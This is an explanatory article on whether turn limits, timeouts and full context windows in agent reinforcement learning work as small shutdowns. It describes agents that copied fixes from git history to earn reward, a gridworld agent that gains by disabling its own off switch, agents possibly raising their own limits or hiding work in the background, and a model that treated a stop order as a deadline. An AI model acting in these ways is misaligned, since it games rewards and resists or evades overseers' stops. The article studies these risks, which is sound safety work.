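# Step limits, timeouts and full context windows as interruptions in the training of AI agents

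## How agents are trained on tasks, and why a cutoff may count as an interruption

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can work on a task over many steps. Agents now repair programs, search the web and fill in spreadsheets. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries a task many times, a program scores the results, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

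Many of these tries end before the agent finishes, because it uses up its allowed steps, time runs out, a tool crashes, or the record of the work grows longer than the model can take in. The agent usually gets no reward for them. Engineers treat these cutoffs as routine, since computing time is expensive and a stuck agent could otherwise run indefinitely. But AI safety researchers have long worried that an agent trained to earn reward will learn to resist shutdown, because it earns nothing once it is switched off. If a cutoff in training works like a small shutdown, a single training run may contain thousands of small shutdowns.

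### One attempt at a software repair

Software repair is a well-documented case, and its tasks usually follow the format of a benchmark, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). *SWE-bench* contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each problem starts with an issue, typically a bug report or feature request, and a copy of the project's code from before the fix. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the project's own fix changes about 33 of them, so much of the work is finding which lines to change.

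One such issue concerns Astropy, a library for astronomers. When a user adds a certain kind of array to a table, Astropy automatically converts it into a special wrapper. The issue is about ending this conversion after first warning users.

An agent given this issue works inside a sandbox, an isolated computer (usually a container) that holds the code and nothing of value to anyone else. Software called the harness runs the model's tools, returns the results and enforces the limits. The harness first shows the model the text of the issue. The model writes some reasoning and a command, such as a search of the code for the wrapper's name. The harness runs the command in the sandbox and adds the output to the conversation. The model then reads the whole conversation and writes its next command. In Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), an openly documented training project, the agent has four tools: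 a command line, a search function, a file editor, and a "finish" command that submits the work.

The conversation grows with every command. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. A long test log or a few large files can fill much of it.

Once the agent submits, the harness runs tests that the agent has not seen. According to *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), which describes a repair agent built for this benchmark, the new code must pass the tests that expose the problem and keep the project's existing tests passing. The second condition is demanding because a typical SWE-bench problem comes with about 50 tests of existing behaviour. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails. This is an outcome reward, which is given only at the end, and it gives no partial credit for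 finding the right file or writing most of a fix. On the Astropy issue, two agents compared in *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) both failed the target tests at the first try.

Liufu and colleagues define an attempt as one complete run, from the original state of the code to the test results for the submitted patch. Other authors call this an episode, a rollout or a trajectory, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it a trial. Under this definition, the agent always submits a patch. In a cutoff, a limit or a failure outside the agent ends the attempt before the agent submits one.

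Agents that use the web or office software go through the same cycle. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe a task in which the agent must search a replica of the Airbnb website for the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates. The agent clicks and types where a repair agent would run commands, and a program checks the final answer.

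### Learning from a comparison

A lone score of 0 or 1 says little, since the task may have been very easy or close to impossible. The usual remedy is to run several attempts at the same task and compare them. Liufu and colleagues run eight at a time. For each attempt they take the average reward of the other seven as a baseline, and subtract it from the attempt's own reward:

advantage = own reward − average reward of the other attempts

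Suppose three of the eight attempts succeed. For a successful attempt, the other seven include two successes, so the baseline is 2/7 and the advantage is 1 − 2/7, or about +0.71. For a failed attempt, the other seven include three successes, so the advantage is 0 − 3/7, or about −0.43. (Liufu and colleagues also divide by the spread of the other rewards, which changes the size of these numbers but not their sign.) The training software then makes the model somewhat more likely to produce the text it wrote in the successful attempts, and somewhat less likely to produce the text it wrote in the failed ones. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

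The advantage applies to everything the model wrote in an attempt, including both good and bad steps. A sensible search in a failed attempt therefore becomes a little less likely, along with the mistake that caused the failure. Training favors useful steps only over many attempts, but it includes enough attempts for this to happen. Together AI ran 512 attempts for each of about 200 updates, or roughly 100,000 attempts in total.

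The reward also doesn't depend on how the agent obtained it. Software projects keep a history of changes, and if the later history is left in the sandbox, an agent can copy the real fix from it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, tested agents in sandboxes with the history intact and the internet open. Of 39 successful attempts, 19 had exploited one of these loopholes, mostly by copying the fix from the history. In training, those attempts would have received the same reward of 1 as an honest repair, and so the same reinforcement. Liu and colleagues therefore delete the history and block the network. But an update can only strengthen behavior that occurred in at least one attempt, so a shortcut that no attempt finds isn't reinforced, however much reward it would have earned.

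Developers treat cutoffs differently in this scheme. Suppose that two of the five failures in the example above were attempts that ran out of turns. In the main training runs of Liu and colleagues, an attempt that runs out of turns, tokens or time gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer, while malformed output gets −1. They reason that an agent that ran out of room made a genuine attempt, and that penalising it further would discourage exploration. Zero is still below the average whenever another attempt has succeeded, so the update would count against everything the agent did in those two attempts. Together AI instead leaves such attempts out of the update, which is known as masking. The agent earns nothing for its work under either approach, but only the first directly discourages what it did before the cutoff.

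### The shutdown problem

The concern about switching agents off is older than today's language-model agents. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a robot that has a red stop button. If being shut down gives a return of 0, the robot gets a higher return by preventing the shutdown when carrying on would bring more than 0, and by switching itself off when carrying on would bring less.

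Let V be the reward an agent can expect if it carries on, q the chance that someone stops it, and c the reward it would give up to make the stop impossible. An agent that leaves the stop mechanism alone expects (1 − q)V, because being stopped loses it the reward. An agent that disables the mechanism expects V − c. Disabling it yields more whenever qV is greater than c, so the incentive to do so grows with the value of the unfinished work and the likelihood of a stop. The agent needs no fear of shutdown or wish to survive to have this incentive.

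Leike and colleagues built a small test of this, in which an agent walks across a grid to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and each time step subtracts 1. The route crosses a tile that, half of the time, freezes the agent until the episode ends. The agent can disable the tile by pressing a button, but reaching the button makes the walk longer. With these numbers, and episodes of at most 100 steps, any detour shorter than 25 steps increases the expected reward, so the agent that earns the most reward is one that tampers with its own off switch. The designers wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. Whether an agent learns to press the button depends on the learning algorithm as well as the rewards.

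Later authors have restated the problem for agents that take instructions. Corrigibility is the usual name for the disposition to accept correction and shutdown from authorised people without resisting. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down on request in the relevant circumstances, does not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition makes the problem hard, because an agent that does nothing is easy to stop.

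One classic argument holds that almost any agent will try to stay switched on, because staying on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad is sceptical of how much such arguments prove. He replies that an agent may have several goals, possibly including respect for what people want, so showing that survival serves one goal does not establish what the agent will do on balance. This is a fair objection to predictions based on an agent's goals, but it applies only partly to the argument from training, which is narrower and involves no claim about goals. If attempts that avert a stop score higher than attempts that do not, the update will favour whatever averted the stop. This can happen only if such attempts occur during training.

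### How far the analogy goes

A cutoff, like a shutdown, ends work before it is finished and loses the reward that the work might have earned, which is the feature that drives the algebra above. Some evidence from outside language models suggests that this loss alone can be enough to teach a system to avoid being stopped. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a controller for a simulated lunar lander and ended the episode whenever an emergency stop was triggered. The stop carried no penalty, yet the controller learned to avoid stops, and its success at landing collapsed. The lander is a far simpler system than a language model, and its learning algorithm estimates future rewards step by step, unlike training that compares whole attempts. The result shows that the mechanism is possible, but not whether it operates in coding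 agents.

The differences between a cutoff and an interruption by a person are at least as important as the similarities. A cutoff happens because a counter reaches its maximum, so there is no instruction for the agent to obey or defy. It also often comes without warning, in which case the agent has nothing to react to. The attempt ends at the cutoff and the model writes nothing afterwards, so training with cutoffs contains no examples of a good or bad response to being stopped. The model can learn from a cutoff only through what the agent did earlier in the attempt.

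The agent usually cannot prevent the cutoff the way the gridworld agent can, because most sandboxes provide no way to remove the turn limit. But it can easily finish sooner or use less of whatever is running out. From the algebra, one would therefore expect training to push mainly towards speed. That expectation is weaker where an agent can reach the settings that control its own limits, or can keep work running after its turn is over.

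### Three things that cutoffs might teach

Whether cutoffs act as interruptions is a question about three different behaviours, and each needs its own evidence.

Training under cutoffs might teach agents to hurry, and this possibility requires the fewest assumptions. If the attempts submitted in time are the ones rewarded, the training update favours whatever made them shorter. That could be a more direct search for the bug, as the developers hope, or skipping the last round of checks.

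Training with a limit might teach agents to put off or avoid the cutoff instead of working within the limit. An agent could trim what it reads to save room in its context window, move a slow job into the background where it doesn't count toward the time limit, or raise the limit. Some of this is ordinary good engineering, but changing a limit without permission is much closer to the gridworld agent walking to the button that prevents its interruption.

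Or it might teach agents to resist a stop request, meaning an instruction from a person or operator to cease work. This possibility worries safety researchers most. It also requires the largest step, because the model would have to apply what it learned from step limits and timeouts to a human instruction. There are signs that models can confuse the two. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work. One request stated that token use had reached 95% of the budget and ordered the agent to terminate immediately. The model Kimi K3 treated this order as a deadline, replying that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

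A model that had learned to race against cutoffs might well respond like this, but so might one that had only learned to finish its tasks, or one that misread the request. Behaviour can also be falsely reassuring. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the off-switch grid to language models as text, and one model scored well because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

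Researchers could separate these explanations by training two groups of agents that differ only in how cutoffs are treated, for instance scoring cut-off attempts 0 in one group and masking them in the other, and then asking both groups to stop in the middle of a task. No such experiment appears to have been published. For now, any link between cutoffs and resistance to being stopped by people has to be inferred from the theory of learning under interruption and from tests on models whose training differed in many other ways.

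## The limits that end an attempt, and how often they do

Several kinds of limit can stop an agent's work during training. They differ in what triggers them, how much the agent knows about them beforehand, and whether the agent can avoid them. The last difference matters most here, because training can teach an agent to handle a limit only if the agent's behaviour affects when the limit is reached.

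| Limit | What sets it off | What the agent sees | What the agent can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | It has used its allowed replies or tool calls | Nothing, unless the harness reports the count | Do more per turn, or submit sooner |
| Context limit | The conversation no longer fits in the context window | A growing conversation, often without a token count | Read and write less |
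| Clock on the attempt | The attempt has taken too long | Usually nothing | Avoid slow commands |
| Clock on one command | A single command has taken too long | An error message, after which work continues | Try a faster command |
| Clock on the tests | The tests of the submitted work take too long | Nothing, since it has already submitted | Write code that runs faster |
| Sandbox crash | The computer that holds the code fails | Usually nothing | Little, apart from avoiding commands that cause crashes |
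| Server error | The software that runs the model fails | Nothing | Nothing |

### Budgets, clocks and crashes

Developers usually set both a turn limit and a context limit, and an attempt ends when it reaches either one. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, count a software repair as cut off if it exceeds either limit, but a submission on the last turn still counts as complete. An agent can save turns by combining several commands into one, but the combined output fills the context window faster. Some harnesses shorten the output to reduce this problem. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, trained a small model to repair scientific simulation code, and their harness passes on at most 4,096 bytes of a command's output, or a page or two of text.

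An agent has to keep count of its remaining budget itself unless the harness provides that information. Tang and colleagues had a second AI model improve their harness during training. One of its additions was a reminder that appears when 30, 12 and 5 turns remain, or when free space in the context window falls below similar thresholds.

A time limit is harder to plan around, because it also counts the time the agent spends waiting for other computers. The web agent in *OpenWebRL* (2026) has separate time limits for the model's replies, the browser's actions, the wait for a sandbox and the whole task. The same work takes longer when the machines are busy, so an attempt can run out of time even if the agent did nothing differently.

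The time limit on a single command is unusual because it does not end the attempt. Liufu and colleagues allow 120 seconds per command, within an attempt of up to 30 minutes. When a command overruns such a limit, the harness stops it and returns an error to the agent. Because the agent can respond to the error, training can directly reinforce a particular response, such as running fewer tests the next time.

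The tests that run after the agent submits its work also have a time limit. In the training system that *Sandman* (2026) describes, the software copies the agent's changes into a fresh sandbox and runs the tests there. Together AI gives these tests 5 minutes, while the official SWE-bench evaluation allows 30. If they take longer than 5 minutes, the fix earns a reward of 0, the same as a wrong fix, even if it is correct. This limit is not a cutoff as defined earlier, because the agent has already finished its work.

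Agents cause some crashes themselves. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which covers the sandboxes that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses for training, describes an agent that searched every file on its machine. The search opened a special system file, which triggered a bug and crashed the core of the operating system. NVIDIA faces a related problem in training its Nemotron 3 Super model, because its sandboxes share memory with the machines that host them. According to NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, a watchdog program kills any process that uses too much memory, and the harness blocks commands that kill other processes by name, since these could shut down the training run.

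It can be hard to tell whether the agent or a server caused a crash. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trains agents in a simulated environment called AppWorld, separates the two kinds of failure and excuses an attempt only when the server traces the fault to itself. According to the paper, there is no known exact method for separating them when an agent can run any code.

Some benchmarks make a similar distinction when they score finished agents. One is Datacurve's DeepSWE, which is separate from Together AI's agent of the same name. According to Epoch AI, an attempt on this benchmark counts as a failure if it exceeds its context window or time limit, but the scoring excludes errors by the model's provider or the infrastructure.

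### Limits in published training runs

The table below gives the limits that five projects set for training and testing their software agents. A dash marks a figure the developers do not give.

| Agent in training | Turns | Context, in tokens | Time for the attempt | Time for the tests | Limits when tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE agent, Together AI | – | – | 20 min of generation | 5 min | 100 turns, 64K tokens |
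| FC-SWE, Liufu and colleagues | 100 | 65,536 | 30 min | – | 100 turns, 64K tokens |
| Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA | 200 | 196,608 | 60 min | – | – |
| HarnessAdapt-RL, Tang and colleagues | 60 | 65,536 | – | – | 150 turns, 128K tokens |
| ScienceIDE, Geng and colleagues | 50 | 65,536 | 45 min | 15 min | – |

Dividing the token and time limits by the turn limit shows which limit an agent is likely to reach first. An agent that used all 200 of NVIDIA's turns would have about 980 tokens and 18 seconds for each. Under Liufu and colleagues' limits, it would have about 650 tokens and 18 seconds. Geng and colleagues allow more, about 1,300 tokens and 54 seconds per turn, which makes sense because their agent may rebuild a large program and run a full simulation in one attempt. Their model used about 800 to 1,100 tokens per turn, so it would normally reach the 50-turn limit before filling the context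 window.

### How often software agents run out of budget

The clearest figures come from Geng and colleagues, who counted every attempt that ended because it ran out of turns or tokens. They ran training separately on two scientific programs, a plasma simulator called LAPS and an ocean model called MITgcm. On LAPS, 39.5% of attempts in the first five updates ended this way, or roughly 250 of 640. In the last five of about 30 updates, the share was down to 6.6%. On MITgcm, it fell from 34.1% to 23.8%.

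Geng and colleagues also describe a run that treated cut-off attempts differently, in which their share rose from 29% to 39% instead of falling. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can train other agents, found that reinforcement learning made attempts longer. Under a 10-minute limit, the untrained model never ran out of time, while most of the trained versions ran out between 4 and 22 times.

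Liufu and colleagues report lower rates. Between updates 61 and 70, 10.5% of attempts in their ordinary training run filled the context window, compared with 5.2% in the run with their new method, which gives the agent a second try after a failure. These figures leave out attempts that reached the limit of 100 interactions, so the full share of cutoffs may be higher, though the average attempt in either run used only about 60 turns. SWE-Master, another software agent, has a cutoff share of about 20%, between these figures and the early ones from Geng and colleagues.

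In the ordinary run of Tang and colleagues, attempts averaged 52.19 turns under a limit of 60. They do not publish the share that were cut off, but the average narrows it down. Let p be the share of attempts that used all 60 turns, and m the average length of the rest. Then

60p + m(1 − p) = 52.19

If the shorter attempts averaged 50 turns, p is about 22%. If they averaged 40, p is about 61%. Successful attempts used about a quarter fewer tokens than the average attempt, which may mean that finished attempts were often much shorter and that the true share is towards the upper end of this range. p can differ from the share of attempts that were cut off, because it includes any that submitted on their 60th turn and excludes any that filled their context window earlier. The average number of turns also depends heavily on how hard the task is for the agent. It fell to 34.16 when Tang and colleagues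 gave the agent hints that spelled out the necessary edit.

The models that Geng, Liufu, Tang and their colleagues trained are small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues also provide some evidence on larger models, from a test that gave fifteen agents an hour for each of 85 hard tasks. An agent built on the Chinese model Qwen ran out of time on 37.3% of its attempts, while one built on Anthropic's Haiku never did. The Haiku agent typically gave up early, spending an average of 7.7 minutes on a failed attempt against 48.5 for the Qwen agent, and was no better at the tasks. A low cutoff rate can therefore mean either that an agent finishes quickly or that it gives up.

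### What a cutoff costs the agent

The argument about shutdown incentives depends on the value of the unfinished work as well as on the chance of being stopped. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) found that their overlong attempts often came from an agent stuck repeating the same steps. Stopping such an agent takes away almost no expected reward.

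In other cases the agent was close to success. Tang and colleagues had a teacher model read records of many training attempts and write general advice. One piece of advice concerned agents that already had a working fix but kept exploring and testing until they hit the limit, and so never submitted it. These agents could have earned the reward by submitting a few turns earlier.

Time limits also affect some agents more than others. In the one-hour test by Geng and colleagues, the model Astra gained only 2 percentage points between the 20th minute and the 60th, while the Qwen agent gained 30.2. If both had worked the same way under a 20-minute limit, Astra would have scored almost as high as it did in an hour, while Qwen would have lost a large part of its score. If cutoffs do create pressure to finish sooner, that pressure is probably strongest on slow but capable agents.

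### Crashes and server errors

In a training system that works well, failures outside the agent are much rarer than exhausted budgets. In one run with 8,464 training attempts, Tang and colleagues logged 3 timeouts, 11 attempts with an unknown reward and 14 errors in producing summaries. Some of these events overlap, but even without overlap they would affect only 0.3% of attempts, far fewer than would have reached the turn limit.

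New or badly built systems fail more often. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, reports that about 16% of a sample of early attempts contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Repairs to the system brought the rate below 2%. Some of these failures don't end the attempt and only give the agent false information about what its commands did. In an extreme case from *Singularity-Bench*, an AI agent that was training another agent misconfigured its own software, and automatic health checks then cancelled 224 of its 455 attempts.

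Other reports describe the failures without saying how many attempts they affected. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on another NVIDIA model, attributes 56% of software failures in training to the engine that generates the model's text and 36% to sandboxes and tools. *Explore More, Drift Less* gives no rate because its developers did not log how many attempts they excluded.

Crashes are also less likely to teach an agent anything about interruption, because most of them happen regardless of what the agent is doing and developers often drop the affected attempts from training. *ClawGym II* (2026), for example, discards attempts with explicit sandbox failures, such as a sandbox that never started.

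### Web and research agents

Web agents work under the same kinds of limit. In *WebGym* (2026), an attempt ends only with an answer or at the step limit, so every attempt without an answer is a cutoff. *Weblica* (2026) allows 25 rounds of interaction per attempt and collects 1,024 attempts for each update. Attempts on the web can also fail because a site is broken or refuses access to automated visitors. Weblica's training discards attempts that an AI judge labels as website failures.

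Agents that research a question across many pages get higher limits. *WebExplorer* (2025) raised its limits in stages, from 50 tool calls and 64K tokens to 75 calls and 96K, then to 100 calls and 128K. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) lists even its research agent's 128K-token context window as a limitation on the most complex tasks.

Developers of web agents seldom publish how often their limits cut off training attempts. The closest figures come from *TreeFlex* (2026), which measured how much context research agents used late in training. In a run with a limit of 32,768 tokens, at least one attempt in ten reached about 33,300, slightly over the limit. In a second run with a much higher limit, 12% of attempts went past 64,000 tokens and the longest reached 254,600. This suggests that a noticeable minority of research attempts would run much longer if the limit allowed it.

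More figures exist for finished agents under test. *Hippo* (2026), an agent that improves without further training its model, had 30 steps for each task on the simulated websites of the WebArena benchmark. Between 2.8% and 10.3% of its completed runs (excluding crashes) reached the limit, depending on the site, with the highest rate on map tasks.

*BrowserForge* (2026) examined 100 runs of a small web agent, also limited to 30 steps, and found that only 11 ended cleanly. It attributed 8 to the step limit and 9 to blocked access. Another 71 involved unproductive repetition, such as repeatedly clicking the same spot while the page stayed the same. Each run went into only one category, and some of the repetitive runs probably also reached the limit, so 8% is best read as a minimum for the share of runs that did.

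Search agents vary even more. *ZipRL* (2026) compared five of them on question-answering tasks and found that the share of runs reaching a final answer ranged from 20% to 98%. The agent with the lowest rate, Search-R1-7B, averaged about eight searches per question, and the paper links its low rate to frequently running out of context. The agent with the highest rate averaged three. None of these tests measured how often the agents were cut off during training, but they make it unlikely that cutoffs are confined to software repair.

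### Why training limits are often tighter

Tang and colleagues gave their agent 60 turns in training but 150 in testing, along with a context window twice as large. The main reason is the compute that longer attempts require. Their ordinary run needed 16,928 training attempts, because each update compares several attempts at the same task. Testing a finished model took 4,326 attempts, three for each of the 1,442 test tasks. A longer limit therefore adds much less compute in testing, and it gives the agent room to read, check its work and submit.

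Long attempts also take up a lot of memory and slow down training. *QUEST* (2026) explains that the standard method has to hold a whole attempt in the graphics processors' memory when it updates the model, which becomes impractical for very long attempts. A simple training system also has to wait for the slowest attempt in each batch before it can update, so one stuck agent delays all the others. Geng and colleagues avoid this by generating new attempts while the previous update is still running. NVIDIA trains its model on software repair in a separate stage because the long attempts would otherwise slow down training on every other task.

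Short limits may also help learning. Tang and colleagues point to earlier work in which shorter attempts made reinforcement learning more stable. Some developers therefore start with a tight limit and loosen it as the model improves, as in WebExplorer. Golubev and colleagues trained their software agent with a context of 65K tokens until its progress slowed, then doubled both the context and the number of turns allowed. The agent's attempts grew longer, and more of them ended in a submission.

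This pattern has exceptions. Liufu and colleagues used the same limits for training and testing, and the research agent in *Long-MDR* (2026) had 75 turns in the final phase of training but only 50 when tested. But where training limits are tighter, an agent reaches its limits more often during training than afterwards. It may also carry habits formed under those limits into much longer tasks. QUEST's agent, for example, never had more than 100 turns in training, but its developers later ran it for more than 200.

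## What the training update does with a cut-off attempt

When an attempt hits a limit, the training software has a record of everything the agent did but no submitted work to test. Developers have to decide what reward to record, whether that reward should count in the baseline for the other attempts, and whether to train the model on the attempt's text. These decisions determine how strongly training favours behaviour that avoids a cutoff.

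### Four treatments of the same attempt

Of the eight attempts at one task in the earlier example, three pass the tests, three submit a fix that fails them, and two run out of turns.

The simplest treatment is zero scoring, as in the main Arctic-SWE runs, where the software treats a cut-off attempt exactly like a wrong fix.

Partial masking keeps the 0 in the baseline but removes the attempt's text from the training loss, the quantity the update is meant to reduce. The two cut-off attempts still lower the average that the software compares the other six with. Geng and colleagues use this treatment for their scientific repair agent. They argue that a cutoff gives no information about whether the work before it was useful, while the missing reward still shows how the group as a whole did. *K2-Horizon* (2026) applies the same treatment to its large language models. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng,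 Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a harsher version for web research agents, counting a cut-off attempt as −0.2 instead of 0 in the baseline. Masking goes back to DAPO, a 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, which left answers that reached the length limit out of the loss.

Full exclusion removes the attempt from both the loss and the baseline, as if the agent had made only six attempts. Developers use it mainly for crashes, though Together AI may also use it for exhausted budgets. The company's compact filtering method extends DAPO's masking to attempts that reach a turn or time limit, but it is unclear from the description whether those attempts' rewards stay in the baseline.

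In forced submission, the harness runs the tests on the code as it stands at the cutoff, even though the agent hasn't submitted it. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the resulting reward by 0.5, so a working fix that the agent never submitted receives half the reward of a submitted one. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains one model on several kinds of task, uses a multiplier of 0.8 for software tasks and 0 for a group of tasks that seldom need long interaction. In that group, an overrun is more likely to come from repeated tool calls or invalid output.

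The table shows the advantages that each treatment would produce in the example, assuming that one of the two cut-off attempts already contained a working fix and that a forced submission receives half the full reward.

| Attempts | Zero scoring | Partial masking | Full exclusion | Forced submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted, passes (3) | +0.71 | +0.71 | +0.60 | +0.64 |
| Submitted, fails (3) | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.60 | −0.50 |
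| Cut off, working fix (1) | −0.43 | not trained on | not trained on | +0.07 |
| Cut off, no working fix (1) | −0.43 | not trained on | not trained on | −0.50 |
| Sum over the six submitted attempts | +0.86 | +0.86 | 0 | +0.43 |

In the last row, which matters most for interruptions, a positive sum means that the update, on balance, makes the agent more likely to submit something, whether right or wrong. Under zero scoring, the two cut-off attempts add a matching push of −0.86 against running out of turns. Partial masking removes this push but keeps the one towards submitting, so the agent still has a reason to finish in time, whereas full exclusion gives it none.

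Partial masking also lets the model learn from some tasks that full exclusion makes useless for training. If five of the eight attempts pass and the other three run out of turns, partial masking gives each success an advantage of +0.43. Under full exclusion, the five remaining attempts all have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the task.

### How hard each treatment pushes towards finishing

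To generalize beyond one example, let p be the chance that an attempt finishes within its limits, and q the chance that a finished attempt passes the tests. Some changes to the model, such as learning to submit as soon as the tests pass, would raise p. The weight on p measures how strongly the average update favours such changes.

The following derivation applies to the plain policy gradient, the basic rule that multiplies each attempt's advantage by the change to the model that would make that attempt's text more likely. Nobody appears to have measured these weights in a real training run. Most projects add clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model, and some divide the advantage by the spread of the rewards. The derivation ignores both, so it is closer to the training of Geng and Song and their colleagues, who clip but don't divide, than to that of Zeng and colleagues,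 who do both.

Under zero scoring, cut-off attempts add nothing, so the average reward is pq. Plain policy gradient training increases this average. A small increase in p raises it by q times that increase, so the weight on finishing is q.

Partial masking requires a different calculation, because the update leaves out the cut-off attempts and so no longer follows the gradient of the average reward. The baseline is still pq. A finished attempt earns q on average, so its average advantage is q − pq, or q(1 − p). The cut-off attempts contribute nothing to offset this, so the weight on finishing is also q(1 − p). This weight shrinks as the agent finishes more often, so an agent that almost always finishes gets almost no push to finish more often.

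With full exclusion, the baseline is q, the average reward of finished attempts only. The average advantage of those attempts is q − q = 0, and the weight is also 0.

For forced submission, let s be the chance that the work at the cutoff passes the tests, and a the factor that discounts its reward. The average reward becomes pq + (1 − p)a·s. A small increase in p replaces some average rewards of a·s with average rewards of q, so the update puts a weight of q − a·s on raising p. It also puts a weight of a(1 − p) on raising s, which favours having a working fix in place whenever the cutoff comes.

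The next table shows these weights for an agent that finishes 80% of its attempts and succeeds in half of those. The values s = 0.243 and a = 0.5 come from Song and colleagues.

| Treatment | Weight on finishing | With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero scoring | q | 0.5 |
| Partial masking | q(1 − p) | 0.1 |
| Full exclusion | 0 | 0 |
| Forced submission | q − as | about 0.38 |

The harsher version that Zeng and colleagues use would give (1 − p)(q + 0.2), or 0.14 with the same numbers. The weight on raising q, the quality of finished work, is p in all of these cases, so the treatments differ in how much weight they put on finishing relative to quality.

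Figures from Geng and colleagues show how the push can change during a run. Early in training on the plasma simulator, finished attempts had an average reward of 0.683 and 39.5% of attempts hit a limit, so the weight under partial masking would have been about 0.27. By the end it would have fallen to 0.06, because few attempts were still being cut off. On the ocean model, where cutoffs stayed common, it would have fallen only from 0.19 to 0.18. Under zero scoring, the weight would have grown in both runs, because it depends only on the reward of finished attempts, which was rising.

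### A careful agent and a fast one

An agent that checks its work more thoroughly will often raise q but lower p, although the algebra assumes that training can change each separately. Suppose a model can work in either of two styles. With the careful style, it finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 80% of those right. With the fast style, it finishes 95% and gets 60% of those right.

With zero scoring, the careful style averages 0.48 over all attempts and the fast style 0.57, so training favours the fast style. Full exclusion counts only finished attempts, which average 0.8 for the careful style and 0.6 for the fast one, so training favours the careful style. Which style training favours can therefore depend on a line in the training code that developers often choose for stability.

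Partial masking also favors the careful style, which is less obvious because this method gives some weight to finishing. If the model uses each style half of the time, the baseline is 0.525. Careful attempts that finish have an average advantage of 0.275, and 60% of careful attempts finish, which gives 0.165 per attempt. For fast attempts, the result is 0.95 × 0.075, or about 0.07. The update strengthens both styles, but the careful one more, so the model comes to use it more often.

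Under forced submission, either the careful style or the fast one can earn more. With a discount of 0.5 and a pass rate of 24.3% for unfinished work, the careful style earns 0.53 and the fast one 0.58. The careful style would earn more if its unfinished work passed the tests slightly more than half of the time, which could happen with an agent that fixes the bug early and spends the rest of its budget on checks.

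Excluding cut-off attempts can favor an agent that rarely finishes. An agent that finished one attempt in twenty, with 90% of those correct, would also beat the fast style under full exclusion, although it would be nearly useless in practice. Developers want some pressure to finish, and a score of zero accurately reflects what an unsubmitted fix is worth to a user who needed it by the deadline. But training limits are often tighter than the limits the agent will later work under, so zero scoring can push the agent to finish sooner than it will need to.

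### What happened when developers compared them

Geng and colleagues trained a small model with and without partial masking. In the unmasked run, which used zero scoring, the average reward rose from 0.339 to 0.573 and then collapsed to 0.078. With masking, it rose from 0.487 to 0.914.

The unmasked agent went from writing 1,125 tokens per turn to 327, but its attempts grew from about 35 turns to 49.5, almost the limit of 50, and it did not learn to finish. The masked agent kept writing about 1,100 tokens per turn, but its attempts shortened from about 32 turns to 24, and the share that were cut off fell from 28.9% to 2.3%.

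Geng and colleagues explain the collapse as a vicious circle. A cut-off attempt contains more text than most others, so its negative advantage falls on more tokens, and the model learns to write less. With less thought and fewer commands in each turn, it gets less done and hits the turn limit more often, which produces more negative advantages. The measured turn lengths and cutoff rates fit this explanation. The researchers also checked whether a mismatch between the software generating the attempts and the software training on them could explain the collapse, and found no sign of a serious one. They did not test their own explanation directly, for example by keeping the penalty but spreading it evenly over long and short attempts. The comparison also uses only one run of each kind, and the two runs started from different rewards.

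The result is also a reason for caution about the derivation. Zero scoring gives the largest weight to finishing, yet here it produced an agent that finished less often. The plain policy gradient should have avoided this on average, so the cause is probably something the algebra leaves out, such as noise from small groups or the size of the update steps.

In web research, the difference was much smaller. In Zeng and colleagues' training, 10% to 15% of attempts ended at a limit. When they trained on these attempts as negative examples instead of masking them, scores fell on all four measures they compared. The drops ranged from 1.3 points on GAIA, a test of general assistants, to 4.2 points on WebWalkerQA, a test of finding answers within websites. They attribute the decline to less stable training but report no collapse.

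Together AI also found that masking helped. It trained a 14-billion-parameter model, smaller than its final agent, with and without compact filtering, and reports that the filter prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. Its explanation is almost the opposite of Geng and colleagues'. An agent may make a correct fix in its first ten steps without knowing it, then edit random files until it runs out of turns. If the attempt earns a reward, the update reinforces the aimless editing along with the fix. With masking, only attempts that the agent chose to submit can earn a reward, which should encourage it to test its work until it is confident.

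This explanation makes sense only if the unfiltered run graded work that the agent had not submitted, because an attempt with a reward of 0 can't reinforce anything. So the comparison was apparently between masking and forced submission at full value. In the algebra above, full value means a = 1, which gives a weight of q − s. That weight is zero when unsubmitted work is as good as submitted work, and training then gives the agent no incentive to learn when to stop. Together AI did not test the explanation separately, for instance by counting how many rewarded attempts contained an accidental fix.

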